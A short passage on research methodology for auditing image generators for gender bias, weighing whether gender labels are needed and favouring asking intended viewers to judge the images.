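Researchers who want to know how a generator draws women can mostly do without gender labels, and by Dong and Wang's standard they should. But researchers who want to know whether women are missing when the prompt names no gender need some way to connect the pictures with women, whether through a label, a cluster or a tie. Asking the intended viewers to make that connection has the advantage of showing who made the judgment and which answers they could give.
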